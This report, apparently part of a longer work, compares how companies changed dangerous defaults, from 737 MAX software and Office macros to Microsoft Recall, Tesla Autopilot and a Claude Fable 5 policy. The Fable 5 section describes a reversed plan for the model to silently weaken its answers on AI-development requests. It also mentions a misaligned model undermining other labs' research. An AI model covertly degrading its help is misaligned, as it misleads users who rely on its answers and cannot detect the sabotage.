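| Change took effect | From November 2020; the grounding had taken the original software out of passenger service in March 2019 |

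### Why the first crash did not stop the flying

The third date comes from Dickson's written answers to the House committee. He stated that the FAA had already decided to require a design change as the permanent remedy when it issued its directive. Boeing's promise to pilots later that month supports this. The evidence that the Lion Air crash triggered the redesign is convincing, because the decision followed within nine days and the committee's account contains no earlier plan to change how MCAS used its sensors. It is still unclear why the aircraft kept carrying passengers in the meantime.

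One possible explanation is that Boeing and the FAA blamed the crew and the mechanics. On 14 February 2019 Bahrami and his colleagues described the crash to DeFazio as a "one-off", and the committee recalls that they mostly blamed the pilots. There were real failings, such as the mechanic's photographs, which supposedly showed the sensor repair but were of a different aircraft. In their final report of October 2019, the Indonesian investigators blamed a combination of design flaws, inadequate training and maintenance problems, according to Euronews (2019). Molloy (2019), in *Lion Air Flight 610*, counts nine contributing factors in that report, which treated Boeing as the starting point of the disaster. The argument that the pilots were inexperienced is weaker, since the captain had more than 5,100 hours on 737s and the first officer more than 4,200.

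Blaming the crew cannot be the whole explanation, because Boeing still decided to redesign MCAS. Blame mainly made the wait for the redesign seem acceptable, since anyone who thought a competent crew would have saved flight 610 could also believe that a reminder to pilots would prevent another crash.

The existence of an easier interim remedy explains the delay better. The FAA could issue a directive within days, and airlines could comply by revising a manual. Grounding the fleet after the first crash would have idled about 240 aircraft and disrupted deliveries of around 30 more a month. Once the directive was in force, the FAA could regard the danger as under control and a late software fix as posing little risk to passengers. Bahrami told the committee's staff that the directive was only an interim measure and that the redesign was the real solution, but agreed that the FAA had decided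 the changes could wait. The second crash happened with the directive in force, and the FAA grounded the fleet within three days.

The two explanations depend on each other. A reminder to pilots could count as a remedy only if pilots were the main cause of the danger. The forecast was based on the same belief, including the assumption that 99 out of 100 pilots would respond correctly.

Something similar happened in the 1970s with the cargo door of the McDonnell Douglas DC-10. In 1972 the door opened in flight near Windsor, Ontario, but the crew was able to land. The FAA accepted an informal agreement with the manufacturer instead of issuing an order. An engineer, Applegate, warned in a memo that the door could fail again. In 1974 a DC-10 crashed near Paris after its cargo door opened in flight.

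The DC-10's warning incident killed nobody, whereas the MAX had already killed 189 people when the FAA chose its interim remedy. The FAA's 2018 directive was also an order, unlike the DC-10 remedy. The order did not help the passengers of flight 302, because it changed what pilots should do and left the software as it was. An early enough deadline for fixing or grounding the aircraft might have helped. The FAA's target of July 2019 would have been too late, but Boeing's six weeks would have run out in early January 2019, two months before the second crash.

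## Software settings: the Windows firewall, Office macros and factory passwords

For over twenty years, Microsoft warned Office users about a dangerous macro setting instead of changing the default, much as the FAA told pilots to be careful after the first 737 MAX crash but left the software as it was. Yet Microsoft turned on the Windows firewall by default about a year after a computer worm showed why it was needed.

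A macro is a small program stored inside a document. An accountant might write one in Excel to build the same report every month. Most Office macros are written in Visual Basic for Applications (VBA). In *Who Needs to Exploit Vulnerabilities When You Have Macros?*, Dormann (2016) considers running a macro equivalent to running any other program on the computer. Someone who lets a downloaded spreadsheet run its macros is therefore trusting a stranger's software, although it feels like reading a document.

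### From Melissa to "Enable Content"

Macro viruses for Word appeared as early as 1995, and by 1998 there were over 1,000 variants for Word and other products, according to CERT/CC (1999), a computer-security centre at Carnegie Mellon University. Cluley, in *Microsoft rolls back plan to block macros by default*, recalls that Microsoft distributed an early macro virus, Concept, on a CD-ROM.

The first confirmed reports of the Melissa virus came on Friday 26 March 1999. By Monday it had reached more than 100,000 computers, and some organisations had to take their email systems offline. One organisation received 32,000 infected messages in 45 minutes. CERT/CC knew of no new vulnerability that Melissa exploited. Office was working as designed, and the virus spread only when someone opened an infected document.

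Microsoft was among the companies hit, although a spokesman told the Los Angeles Times (1999) that it had suffered no problems. Microsoft (1999) publicly described macros as a useful feature that malicious hackers had abused, and said it was alerting customers by email and on its website.

Office 97 already warned users that macros could harm their computers, and Melissa spread anyway. Dormann traces how the warning then changed. In Office 2000, the obvious button, OK, opened the document with its macros turned off. Office 2007 replaced the pop-up warning with a bar above the document, but users still had to go through a screen that explained the risk before they could enable macros. Office 2010 reduced this to a bar with a single button, "Enable Content", and no explanation. Users could still reach a fuller warning by clicking some text, but the text did not look clickable, and Dormann found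 it only when he had almost finished writing his article. He calls the 2010 design a step backwards and suspects that Microsoft wanted to simplify the choice.

So the danger of Office's default setting varied over the two decades. In both 2000 and 2010, macros stayed off until the user acted, but the 2010 version made turning them on the easiest thing to do, and a criminal only had to persuade someone to click once. Microsoft weakened the protection before macro attacks returned in force. CISA's *Increased Risks from Macro-Based Malware* (2016), a US government alert, reported a resurgence by June 2016.

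### An optional block

In March 2016 Microsoft reported that 98 per cent of the threats to Office recently detected by its email-protection service for businesses used macros. Many of those attacks would have failed, but some had serious targets. Dark Reading's *Why Microsoft's New Office 2016 Macro Control Feature Matters* reports an investigator's finding that spreadsheets with macros had delivered malware of the kind that infected power distribution centres in Ukraine.

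Microsoft responded by adding a setting to Office 2016 that let administrators block macros in Word, Excel and PowerPoint files from the internet. Employees had no button to override the block. Customers most often asked for the same setting in Office 2013, and Microsoft added it that October.

The setting was off by default. Sophos' *Office macro security* points out that turning it on was easy in theory but awkward for small businesses and home users. The optional block mainly helped organisations with a competent IT department, which were probably already better protected.

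Dormann gives the example of an organisation with 10,000 people, ten of whom need macros for their work in finance. If everyone can run macros, the other 9,990 are exposed to the risk without any benefit. An administrator could now fix this for one organisation, but only Microsoft could fix it for users without one.

### The block of 2022 and its withdrawal

In February 2022 Microsoft announced that Office would block macros from the internet by default. Windows labels files from outside, and five Office programs would check for the label. If they found it, they would replace the "Enable Content" button with a "Learn More" button that led to an explanation. Users could still unblock a file they trusted, but they had to save it and change its properties first.

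Jachimowicz and colleagues found no clear link between a default's effect and how easy it was to switch in the experiments they reviewed. Those experiments did not test what happens when a criminal urges people to switch, in which case a few extra steps can matter a great deal.

TechTarget's *Microsoft disables VBA macros by default* reported that the reason for the timing was unclear, and Microsoft declined to comment. The announcement mentions a sharp rise in ransomware (software that locks up an organisation's data until it pays), the growth of remote working and the pandemic's effect on staffing. Those pressures were real, but the case for a block had been strong since 2016. Microsoft also said it had recommended the optional block for years and that many customers used it. Their experience may have reassured the company that blocking macros by default would work.

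Microsoft began testing the change with preview users on 12 April. In early July a customer asked on Microsoft's online forum whether the company had undone it in the main release of Office. An employee, Angela Robertson, replied on 6 July, "Based on feedback received, a rollback has started" (The Hacker News, 2022). She apologised that the rollback had begun before Microsoft announced it.

Two days later the company called the withdrawal temporary and said it wanted to make the block easier to use. It did not explain what the feedback was. Duo's *Microsoft Rolls Back Strategy to Block Office Macros by Default* quotes Sherrod DeGrippo of the security company Proofpoint, who found the decision "puzzling" and expected attackers to return to macros.

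Users complained in the comments under Microsoft's announcement, some of which were posted after the block took effect. One man, whose whole business was making Excel reports for clients, heard from them daily about files that no longer worked. Another user found that the same attachment carried the internet label for some colleagues but not for others. A third commenter's company had bought a digital certificate to reassure its clients' IT departments. No Longer Set's *Microsoft Backtracks (Temporarily?) on Policy to Block All Macros* (2022), by an Office developer who thought the policy was sound, describes a collective rage that Microsoft had not expected.

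Users complain when a system wrongly refuses them, as Saltzer and Schroeder noted, but people whom a block has saved from an attack usually never find out. Nearly all the feedback from daily use of the Office macro block in July 2022 was therefore bound to come from people it had inconvenienced. Complaints can also push a default towards safety, as they did with Microsoft's Recall feature in 2024.

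Microsoft resumed the main rollout on 27 July, three weeks after Robertson's comment. The only improvement it mentioned in its notice was clearer guidance for users and administrators on files in places such as shared network drives. If the rollout needed nothing else, much of the anger was about being surprised, and the company could have avoided that by publishing the guidance first. Criticism from security researchers may also have hastened the rollout's return, although Microsoft published nothing to confirm this.

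The business version of Office that updates most slowly received the block on 10 January 2023, according to Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office*. Project, a planning program, did not receive it until August 2024. The change does not affect Office on Macs, phones or the web.

### What the attackers did

Proofpoint's *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* (2022) tracks email campaigns with malicious attachments. Between October 2021 and June 2022, the use of attachments with macros fell by about 66 per cent. For VBA macros alone, Computer Weekly reports just under 70 campaigns in October and just over 21 in June. Over the same period, the number of campaigns that used archives, disk images or Windows shortcuts rose by nearly 175 per cent.

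Criminals seem to have responded to Microsoft's announcements rather than to the block itself, which most users did not have until late July. Microsoft said in October 2021 that it would turn off an older kind of Excel macro, and it announced the VBA block in February 2022. Monthly counts are also noisy, because one large criminal group can shift them. A single group caused a spike in the older Excel macros in March 2022.

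Later figures confirm the fall. Proofpoint's *Crime Finds a Way* (2023) reports that macro campaigns dropped by nearly 66 per cent in 2022 and had "barely made an appearance" in the early months of 2023. IBM, using its own data, found 93 per cent less spam with VBA macro documents in 2023 than in 2022. Proofpoint attributes the shift largely to Microsoft's change of default. So steep a fall in a technique that criminals had favoured for years is hard to explain otherwise.

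The criminals switched to other methods. CyberScoop's *Cybercriminals have adapted since Microsoft’s decision to block macros* (2023) describes one group that had used macros almost exclusively and then tried up to six methods in a single month. When Microsoft partly closed off disk images in November 2022, criminals used those less too, and some groups turned to PDF files. All these figures are counts of attempted attacks, so they don't show how many fewer people were harmed. The block did take away an easy and reliable method, and the criminals have had to keep finding new ones.

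### The firewall

A firewall on a personal computer blocks incoming connections that its user has not requested. Windows XP, released in October 2001, came with one, but it was off by default, which spared users some trouble with shared printers, home networks and games.

On 11 August 2003 the Blaster worm began to spread through a flaw in Windows. It spread without users doing anything, and they often learned of it when their computers kept restarting. Microsoft later estimated that it had infected at least eight million machines. The worm also contained instructions to attack Microsoft's update website.

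By October 2003 Microsoft had announced that its next big update to Windows XP would turn the firewall on. Another worm, Sasser, spread before Microsoft finished that update, Service Pack 2, in August 2004. Microsoft gave the update free to existing users, so the safer default could reach computers that people already owned.

| | Windows firewall off by default | Macros from the internet a click away |
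|---|---|---|
| Hazard first documented | October 2001 at the latest, when Windows XP came with a firewall for the purpose | 1995 |
| First serious harm | August 2003 at the latest (Blaster) | March 1999 at the latest (Melissa) |
| Change decided | By October 2003 | By February 2022 |
| Change took effect | August 2004, as users installed Service Pack 2 | From 27 July 2022; January 2023 for the slowest business version |

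There is evidence that the Blaster worm influenced Microsoft's decision to turn the Windows firewall on by default. In January 2002 Gates told all staff in a memo that security should come before new features and that products should be secure out of the box. Microsoft still left the firewall off in a major update to Windows XP that September, and turned it on only after Blaster. The timing alone would be weak evidence, because worms were so common in those years that one would have preceded the decision whenever Microsoft made it.

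### Why one change took a year and the other two decades

"Two decades" slightly exaggerates the delay over macros. The design of Office 2000 was fairly safe, and Dormann's article and the government alert both treat the attacks of the mid-2010s as a comeback. But Microsoft had its 98 per cent figure in March 2016 and still took more than six years to change the default.

Technical difficulty explains little of Microsoft's delay in blocking macros in files from the internet. Service Pack 2, the update that turned on the firewall, also introduced the label that marks such files. From 2010, Office opened these files in a protected mode that disabled macros, though users could leave it with a click. Microsoft could therefore tell which files were risky at least twelve years before it blocked their macros.

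Blaster struck millions of people within days and embarrassed Microsoft as well as its customers, whereas macro attacks came as thousands of separate break-ins. Each organisation could see only its own, and was often inclined to blame the employee who had clicked. Deaths among American brakemen were similarly spread out, and official counts helped bring about a law. Microsoft made its own count of macro attacks in 2016, but no regulator was ready to act on it, and the company offered customers an option.

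Visibility cannot be the whole explanation, because Melissa was about as visible as a computer virus could be in 1999. It needed someone to open a document, which made a better warning seem like a sensible remedy. But Microsoft could have blamed users for Blaster too, because it had released a patch nearly four weeks earlier and the infected machines were those without it.

The disruption each change caused probably made the bigger difference. Few home users needed strangers' computers to connect to theirs, and a program that did need incoming connections could ask for an exception. Service Pack 2 interfered with some software, but only modestly, and Microsoft could tell people how to fix it. Blocking macros interfered with the daily work of paying customers, some of whom had built whole businesses on them. Those customers knew exactly what they were losing. Far more people stood to gain,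 but few of them could have known that they would otherwise fall victim to a macro attack. Microsoft's withdrawal of the macro block in July 2022 supports this explanation, since complaints were enough to halt a change that security experts had wanted for years.

Two decisions by one company aren't enough to separate these causes properly. With the firewall, Microsoft faced a highly publicised worm and had an easy fix, and nobody can say whether it would have acted as fast with only one of the two.

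### Factory passwords

Much of the harm from factory-set passwords falls on people who neither made nor bought the product. For years, manufacturers of cameras, routers and video recorders gave every unit of a model the same username and password, often printed in the manual. This simplified installation and customer support, but anyone who knew the password for one unit could get into any other whose owner had not changed it. The US government warned about the practice in June 2013.

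In 2016 malicious software called Mirai took over devices of this sort, about 600,000 at its peak, and its operators used them to flood websites with traffic. In September they knocked the security journalist Brian Krebs's site offline. On 21 October an attack on Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites, made Twitter, Netflix, Reddit and many other services hard to reach for much of the day.

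A hijacked camera kept working, so its owner might not notice anything, and the manufacturer had already been paid. Neither had much reason to spend money on protecting companies such as Netflix, so manufacturers did not face the usual pressure from dissatisfied customers. One Chinese maker of camera components announced a recall of some products in the United States, but elsewhere the change came mainly through legislation.

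California acted first, with a law signed in September 2018 that took effect in January 2020. It requires manufacturers of connected devices to give them reasonable security features. If people can log in to a device from outside the home network, the manufacturer can comply by giving each unit its own password or by making the user set one before first use. The law applies to devices sold in California, but a manufacturer may find it cheaper to make one version for everybody.

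The British government first tried a voluntary code of practice, published in October 2018, whose first item was an end to default passwords. Too few manufacturers followed it, and Parliament passed the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act in December 2022. The rules have been in force since 29 April 2024. Each product must have a unique password or one that the user chooses, and a unique password must not be easy to guess from, say, a serial number. Manufacturers must also say how people can report security problems and how long updates will continue. The maximum fine is £10 million or 4 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

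The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act is much broader, covering most hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. It requires manufacturers to sell these products with a "secure by default configuration", although a manufacturer and a business customer can agree on a different configuration for a tailor-made product. Users must also be able to return a product to its original state. The duty would apply to a firewall or a macro setting as much as to a password, so regulators will not need a new law for each dangerous default. However, they will have to decide what counts as secure, which is harder than checking whether two cameras share a password.

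The Act entered into force in December 2024, but its duties apply in stages. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, including those in products already on sale. The secure-by-default duty applies from 11 December 2027, more than eleven years after the attack on Dyn. Products placed on the market before that date are exempt from this duty unless someone substantially modifies them.

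## Changes made before any accident: a hackable Jeep, Microsoft Recall and Claude Fable 5

The laws against factory passwords came after the Mirai attacks. Before any known accident, three companies each changed a default that outsiders considered dangerous. Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles in July 2015, three days after a magazine described how two researchers had remotely taken control of a moving Jeep. In June 2024 Microsoft decided to leave Recall, a Windows feature that stores images of the user's screen, off unless the user asked for it. In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that it would make a hidden limit on its model Claude Fable 5 visible, one day after launching the model. Fiat Chrysler's response was slower than these dates suggest, because the company had known about the problem for 18 months.

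### The Jeep

Many Fiat Chrysler vehicles from the 2013 to 2015 model years had a radio with a mobile-phone connection. In January 2014 an outside security test found a weakness in it. FCA US (2015), the group's American company, later admitted in a chronology for the regulator that a communications port accepted commands from unauthenticated sources and that the radio's firewall rules were "widely open by default". The company had left the port open by mistake.

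The radio's supplier began work on improvements at once, and new vehicles started to receive them in July 2014. Vehicles already on the road did not get them for another year.

Security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek were studying the same vehicles and privately told Chrysler about their findings months before publishing them. Senator Edward Markey's office (2015) complained that Chrysler had known of the gap for nearly nine months, but by the company's own chronology it had known for twice as long.

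In a public demonstration, Wired reporter Andy Greenberg drove a 2014 Jeep Cherokee on a highway in St Louis while the researchers, Miller and Valasek, interfered with it remotely. They brought it from 70 miles an hour to a halt, according to Dark Reading's *Chrysler Recalls 1.4 Million Vehicles After Jeep Hacking Demo*, and could also control a Jeep's steering and brakes and make the accelerator fail. The demonstration showed that the weakness affected more than the radio.

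The company's chronology and NHTSA's *ODI RESUME* (2015), the notice with which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an inquiry, give the order of events:

| July 2015 | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 | A company committee approves free software updates and letters to owners |
| 15 | The company tells NHTSA that it plans a service bulletin, which is less formal than a recall |
| 16 | The company releases the update |
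| 20 | NHTSA receives the researchers' written report |
| 21 | Wired's article appears; NHTSA asks for a safety recall |
| 22–23 | The mobile network, Sprint, blocks outside access to the open port |
| 23 | The company decides on a recall |
| 24 | The company announces the recall; NHTSA opens its inquiry |

The update therefore came out five days before the article, though the company knew by then what the researchers had found. According to Tom's Guide's *Chrysler Recalls 1.4 Million Cars for Remote-Hack Fix*, the company had publicised neither the weakness nor the fix. Owners had to download the software themselves or visit a dealer, so an unpublicised update would probably have reached few of them.

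NHTSA's request turned this into a recall. The agency had known of the planned bulletin for six days and had had the researchers' report for one day, so either the report or the publicity could explain why it acted on the 21st. The company's committee insisted that the weakness was not a defect under the law, but agreed to a recall out of what it called an abundance of caution. The company was already facing penalties from NHTSA for delays in earlier recalls, which gave it a reason not to refuse. Mark Rosekind, the head of NHTSA, said the recall set "an important precedent" for security weaknesses in cars (Carrier Management, 2015).

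Fiat Chrysler played down the danger, saying in a statement quoted by PBS that the manipulation had required extensive technical knowledge and prolonged physical access to a vehicle. PBS warned that many vehicles could stay vulnerable because owners did not have to bring them in. The network block limited that risk because it worked without action by owners, and most vehicles eventually got the update. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017) shows that the company had dealt with 38 per cent of them by October 2015 and nearly 99 per cent by July 2017.

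When NHTSA closed its inquiry in January 2016, it knew of no crash or injury. NHTSA's *ODI RESUME* (2016) records 30 reports from owners who suspected hacking, none confirmed. Twenty-six came after the article, and most concerned features such as the radio, navigation system or air conditioning. The publicity had evidently led owners to blame hacking for ordinary faults.

### Microsoft Recall

Microsoft announced Recall in May 2024 as a leading feature of its Copilot+ PCs, a new class of laptop with chips designed to run AI. Recall saves an image of the screen every few seconds so that the user can search for almost anything they have done on the computer. Early testers found that it was on by default, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft backtracks on new Recall feature*.

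A record of everything on a screen will include private messages, bank details and sometimes passwords. Anyone who got into the computer might be able to read months of it. Security researcher Alexander Hagenah showed how little protection the first version of Recall had by publishing TotalRecall, a program that collected the stored images and text. "There is no rocket science behind all this," he wrote, as quoted in HotHardware's *Microsoft Flips Off AI Recall After Alarming Privacy Backlash Concerns*.

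On 7 June, eleven days before the laptops went on sale, Microsoft changed the default. Its *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* said that Recall would stay off unless the buyer turned it on during set-up. Users would also have to sign in with Windows Hello, which checks a face, fingerprint or PIN, to search their history. The images would stay encrypted until they signed in.

Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Reconsiders Controversial Windows Recall Feature* (2024) quotes Pavan Davuluri, the head of Windows, as writing that Microsoft had heard "a clear signal" even before customers had the feature. Tom's Hardware mentions concerns from regulators as well as customers. Microsoft's security programme already called for products to be "secure by default", a phrase that also appears in the June announcement. But this principle had not stopped the company from planning to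 turn Recall on by default, just as Bill Gates's 2002 memo had not been enough to get the Windows firewall turned on.

Six days later Microsoft withdrew Recall from the launch. 9to5Mac (2024) reprinted the notice, which said that members of the Windows Insider Program, who test unfinished versions of Windows, would get Recall first. In September the company published *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (2024), which described the new design. According to Voss's timeline, testers received the redesigned version in November, and it became generally available on Copilot+ PCs in April 2025. ITPro's *Third time lucky?* confirms that users had to opt in, and that Recall now stored its images encrypted on the computer, where Microsoft could not read them.

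Microsoft made Recall opt-in less than three weeks after announcing it, but took until the following spring to make the feature safer. The opt-in protected people who left Recall off, but anyone who turned it on still depended on the quality of the redesign. Few people seem to have checked it. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont, quoted in Pixel Envy's *Microsoft Is Bringing Recall Back to Windows*, found in April 2025 that nobody had published research on Recall for almost a year and that news articles were repeating Microsoft's assurances. He saw real improvements in security and set-up, but applications still could not opt out of being recorded. People who send messages to a Recall user cannot opt out either, so the reversal is partial.

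The dispute continued in 2026 and is now about how well Recall protects the people who choose to use it. Hagenah released a new program, TotalRecall Reloaded, which he says can still extract Recall's data after prompting the user to sign in. Microsoft denies that this reveals a flaw, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft's Recall tool is back and still has major security concerns*. GeekWire cites a January report in Windows Central that Microsoft was rethinking Recall.

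### Claude Fable 5's hidden limits

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use, but adds safeguards for general release. In Anthropic's apps, if a classifier (a program that sorts requests) detected a question about a risky area of cybersecurity or biology, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user was told.

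The first version of the accompanying safety document set out a different arrangement for requests about developing advanced language models, such as designing chips for them. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the passage. Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would make the model's help less effective without telling the user. The company expected this to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations. The passage rules out a silent switch to a less capable model, which is how *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes the arrangement.

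Readers took about a day to find the passage in the 319-page document and start objecting. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, disliked the idea of a model that "silently corrupts its replies" to hold back research. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the approach "shockingly hostile". Will Brown of the start-up Prime Intellect felt that Anthropic was telling the public it trusted nobody else to do AI research. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5* quotes Ball and Brown.

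On 10 June Anthropic backed down and changed the policy. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), a post named after Maxwell Zeff's WIRED article reporting the change, quotes the company's statement: "We made the wrong tradeoff and we apologize for not getting the balance right." Requests that triggered the limit would now go visibly to Opus 4.8, as flagged requests about cybersecurity and biology already did. Developers using the model through their own software would get a refusal with a reason.

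Anthropic also explained why it had hidden the limit. People can probe a visible safeguard to find out what triggers it, so it has to be robust, and that takes time. A hidden one can be narrower and refuse fewer harmless requests, and using one let the company launch sooner. Users can now see every refusal, but some may have more of their harmless requests refused.

The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) records the new behaviour on 11 June. It was in use for about a day before Anthropic had to disable the whole model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that a government order of 12 June barred foreign nationals from using the model because of concern about a way to bypass its safeguards. The government lifted the order on 30 June.

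### Whether the hidden limit was a safety hazard

Anthropic had introduced the limit as a safety measure. It worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems without equal safeguards, although it said it was unsure how serious this risk was. In its statement to Fortune, it gave two further reasons: its terms of service already prohibited customers from using Claude to build competing models, and it did not want to help foreign adversaries catch up with the United States in AI chips.

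The commercial reason made critics suspicious of the other reasons. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, proposed that the company with the best model should stop using it for its own frontier research and let everyone else have it. On this view, the dispute was about competition, and the likely effect of the hidden limit was wasted time and money. Nobody has shown that the limit harmed anyone.

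The better argument that the limit was hazardous is that it was secret. A customer who received a deliberately weakened answer would not know to complain, unlike the wrongly refused users in Saltzer and Schroeder's argument, and might rely on the answer. The secrecy also prevented outsiders from checking the figure of 0.03 per cent. The limit also applied to the development of powerful AI systems, where an unnoticed error could matter a good deal.

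The same system card lists undermining research at other AI developers as one way a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues aims its makers did not intend, could contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic's hidden limit was different because the company chose it deliberately and disclosed it in print. Still, a customer who received bad help would have had difficulty telling whether the limit or a misaligned model was the cause.

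Fable 5 is a much weaker example of a hazardous default than the Jeep, because serious harm was possible but would have needed a chain of unlucky events. It is better evidence of how quickly a company can reverse a default when its customers object.

### Evidence, publicity and the cost of changing

| | Jeep | Recall | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard first documented | January 2014 | May 2024 | By 9 June 2026, if it was a hazard |
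| First serious harm | None known | None known | None known |
| Change decided | By July 2014 for new vehicles; 14 July 2015 for an update to older ones; 23 July 2015 for the recall | 7 June 2024 | 10 June 2026 |
| Change took effect | From July 2014 in new vehicles; 23 July 2015 for the network block; updates continued into 2017 | November 2024 for testers; April 2025 generally | About 11 June 2026 |
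| Trigger | Demonstration | Demonstration and protest | Protest |

The Jeep case is the best one for separating the effect of evidence from that of publicity, because Fiat Chrysler had the evidence for so long before the publicity. Evidence alone was enough for the company to put the fix into new vehicles within six months. Owners of older vehicles got nothing until July 2015, when the company approved the update, contacted the regulator, had the port blocked and agreed to a recall, all within ten days.

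The January 2014 test had identified only a potential weakness, and Miller and Valasek proved that someone could use it to interfere with the brakes. The older vehicles' software may also have needed months of work. But the network block seems to have needed only a day of testing before Sprint applied it nationwide, and the company's chronology gives no reason why it could not have come earlier. Publicity, or the prospect of it, is the most likely explanation for the timing.

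Microsoft and Anthropic learned even less about their own products. Microsoft had designed Recall's storage and could have worked out what Hagenah's program would find. Anthropic's critics had no evidence beyond what Anthropic had published. Both companies instead discovered how strongly people objected. The evidence still mattered because it made the objections more convincing. Microsoft could have answered a vague worry about privacy with reassurance, but that was difficult once anyone could download TotalRecall and try it.

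A vivid demonstration is probably most useful when the people at risk cannot see the danger. Jeep owners had no reason to think about their radio's firewall until a reporter lost control of his car, and a paragraph about it in a long document would probably have gone unnoticed. Such a paragraph was enough in the case of Fable 5 because the people affected were AI researchers, who read such documents and have large audiences online.

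All three companies also had an easy first step. Microsoft could change a set-up screen, Anthropic could reuse the visible switch it had built for other topics, and Fiat Chrysler could ask Sprint to block a port. The harder work, such as Recall's new storage and the updates to more than a million vehicles, came later or cost more.

Recall had not yet gone on sale and Fable 5 was a day old, so hardly anyone depended on the original defaults. Office users, by contrast, had built businesses on macros. The Jeeps had been on the road for up to three years, but drivers had no use for an open port, so closing it upset nobody. A product's newness may therefore matter mainly because few users would lose anything by the change.

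Luck also partly determines which reversals come before an accident. The weakness in the older Fiat Chrysler vehicles remained for 18 months after the company learned of it, and as far as anyone knows, no criminal used it. If one had in the spring of 2015, the company might have made the same changes a few months earlier, and the recall would now look like a response to an accident.

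## Tesla Autopilot and the monitoring of drivers

Fiat Chrysler needed two years to update nearly all the vehicles it had recalled, but Tesla can send new software to its cars wirelessly. Even so, more than seven years passed between the death of a driver using Autopilot in Florida in May 2016 and Tesla's recall of about two million cars in December 2023.

Autopilot combines Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which keeps to a set speed and slows down behind other vehicles, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. Engineers class it as Level 2 on a scale of automation from 0 to 5. The car steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver has to watch the road the whole time and take over if anything goes wrong.

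### Where Autopilot worked and how it checked attention

Drivers could turn on Autopilot on almost any road with clear lane markings, a default that was disputed. Tesla described Autosteer in its manual as suitable only for highways with entry and exit ramps, where no traffic crosses. This limit mattered because Autopilot could not reliably detect a vehicle crossing its path.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates accidents, examined this after the Florida crash. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) explains that the software already identified the type of road from satellite positioning and map data, and used this to limit the car's speed. Tesla could have used the same information to keep Autopilot off on unsuitable roads.

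The other disputed default was how the car checked that the driver was paying attention. It measured force on the steering wheel, and the weight of a resting hand was often enough to pass the check. In the software of early 2016, a driver travelling faster than 45 miles an hour could let go for between one and five minutes before the first warning. At lower speeds the car normally gave no warning, except on some curves. A driver could also pass the check by holding the wheel while looking at a phone.

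### Why drivers stop watching

Psychologists had studied this problem long before Autopilot. The NTSB cites research from 1993 onwards showing that people are poor at monitoring automated systems, a job that demands constant attention but rarely requires action. If a system works well for a long time, its user comes to trust it and may respond badly when it fails. Making Autopilot more reliable could therefore make its remaining mistakes more dangerous, because fewer drivers would be ready for them.

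NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) describes research by NHTSA, the regulator in the Jeep case, in which drivers were more attentive when prompted after two seconds of disengagement than after seven. Warnings that combined two signals, such as a light and a sound, were better than single signals at getting drivers to take back control. A United Nations regulation, due to take effect in 2018, required lane-keeping systems to warn drivers after 15 seconds without hands on the wheel and to switch off after a minute.

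Some manufacturers were starting to monitor drivers with cameras. The 2018 Cadillac CT6 had an infrared camera that tracked the position of the driver's head. But several of Tesla's competitors, including BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Volvo, still monitored drivers through the steering wheel in some models, so Tesla's method was not unusual at the time.

### The Florida crash of 2016

On 7 May 2016 a Tesla Model S was travelling at 74 miles an hour near Williston, Florida, when a truck turned left across its path. The car went under the trailer, which sheared off its roof, and the driver died. Neither he nor the car had braked, although he could have seen the truck in time to prevent the crash. Vehicles could cross the road's central strip, so it was not the kind of road for which Tesla intended Autosteer.

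Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip. In that time the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. It displayed seven visual warnings and followed six of them with a chime. Touching the wheel restarted the warning sequence, so a driver could repeat the cycle indefinitely.

In September 2016 Tesla updated the software in all its cars. On roads it considered suitable, a driver going faster than 45 miles an hour with their hands off the wheel now got a warning after two minutes, or three if there was a vehicle ahead. Between 8 and 45 miles an hour, the warning still came after ten minutes. A driver who got three warnings lost the use of Autosteer for an hour or until they restarted the car. Tesla did not stop drivers from using Autopilot on unsuitable roads.

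NHTSA had opened its own inquiry that June to examine the design and performance of the automated systems in use during the crash (Habib, *Investigation PE 16-007*). It found that Tesla's emergency braking generally prevented collisions with vehicles ahead but did not respond effectively to crossing traffic. None of the manufacturers it contacted had designed their braking systems of that period to handle crossing traffic. In 2017, NHTSA concluded that Tesla's crash-avoidance systems had no design defect.

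In September 2017 the NTSB found that the crash was probably caused by the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the Tesla driver's inattention. It listed Autopilot's design as a contributing factor because the system had let the Tesla driver disengage from driving for long periods and use Autopilot in ways that Tesla warned against.

### An investigator that could only recommend

The NTSB asked six manufacturers to restrict systems like Autopilot to the conditions they were designed for, and to develop better ways of sensing whether drivers were paying attention. It also asked NHTSA to find a way to verify the restrictions. The NTSB can investigate and make recommendations but cannot enforce them, whereas NHTSA can require a manufacturer to recall vehicles that have a safety defect.

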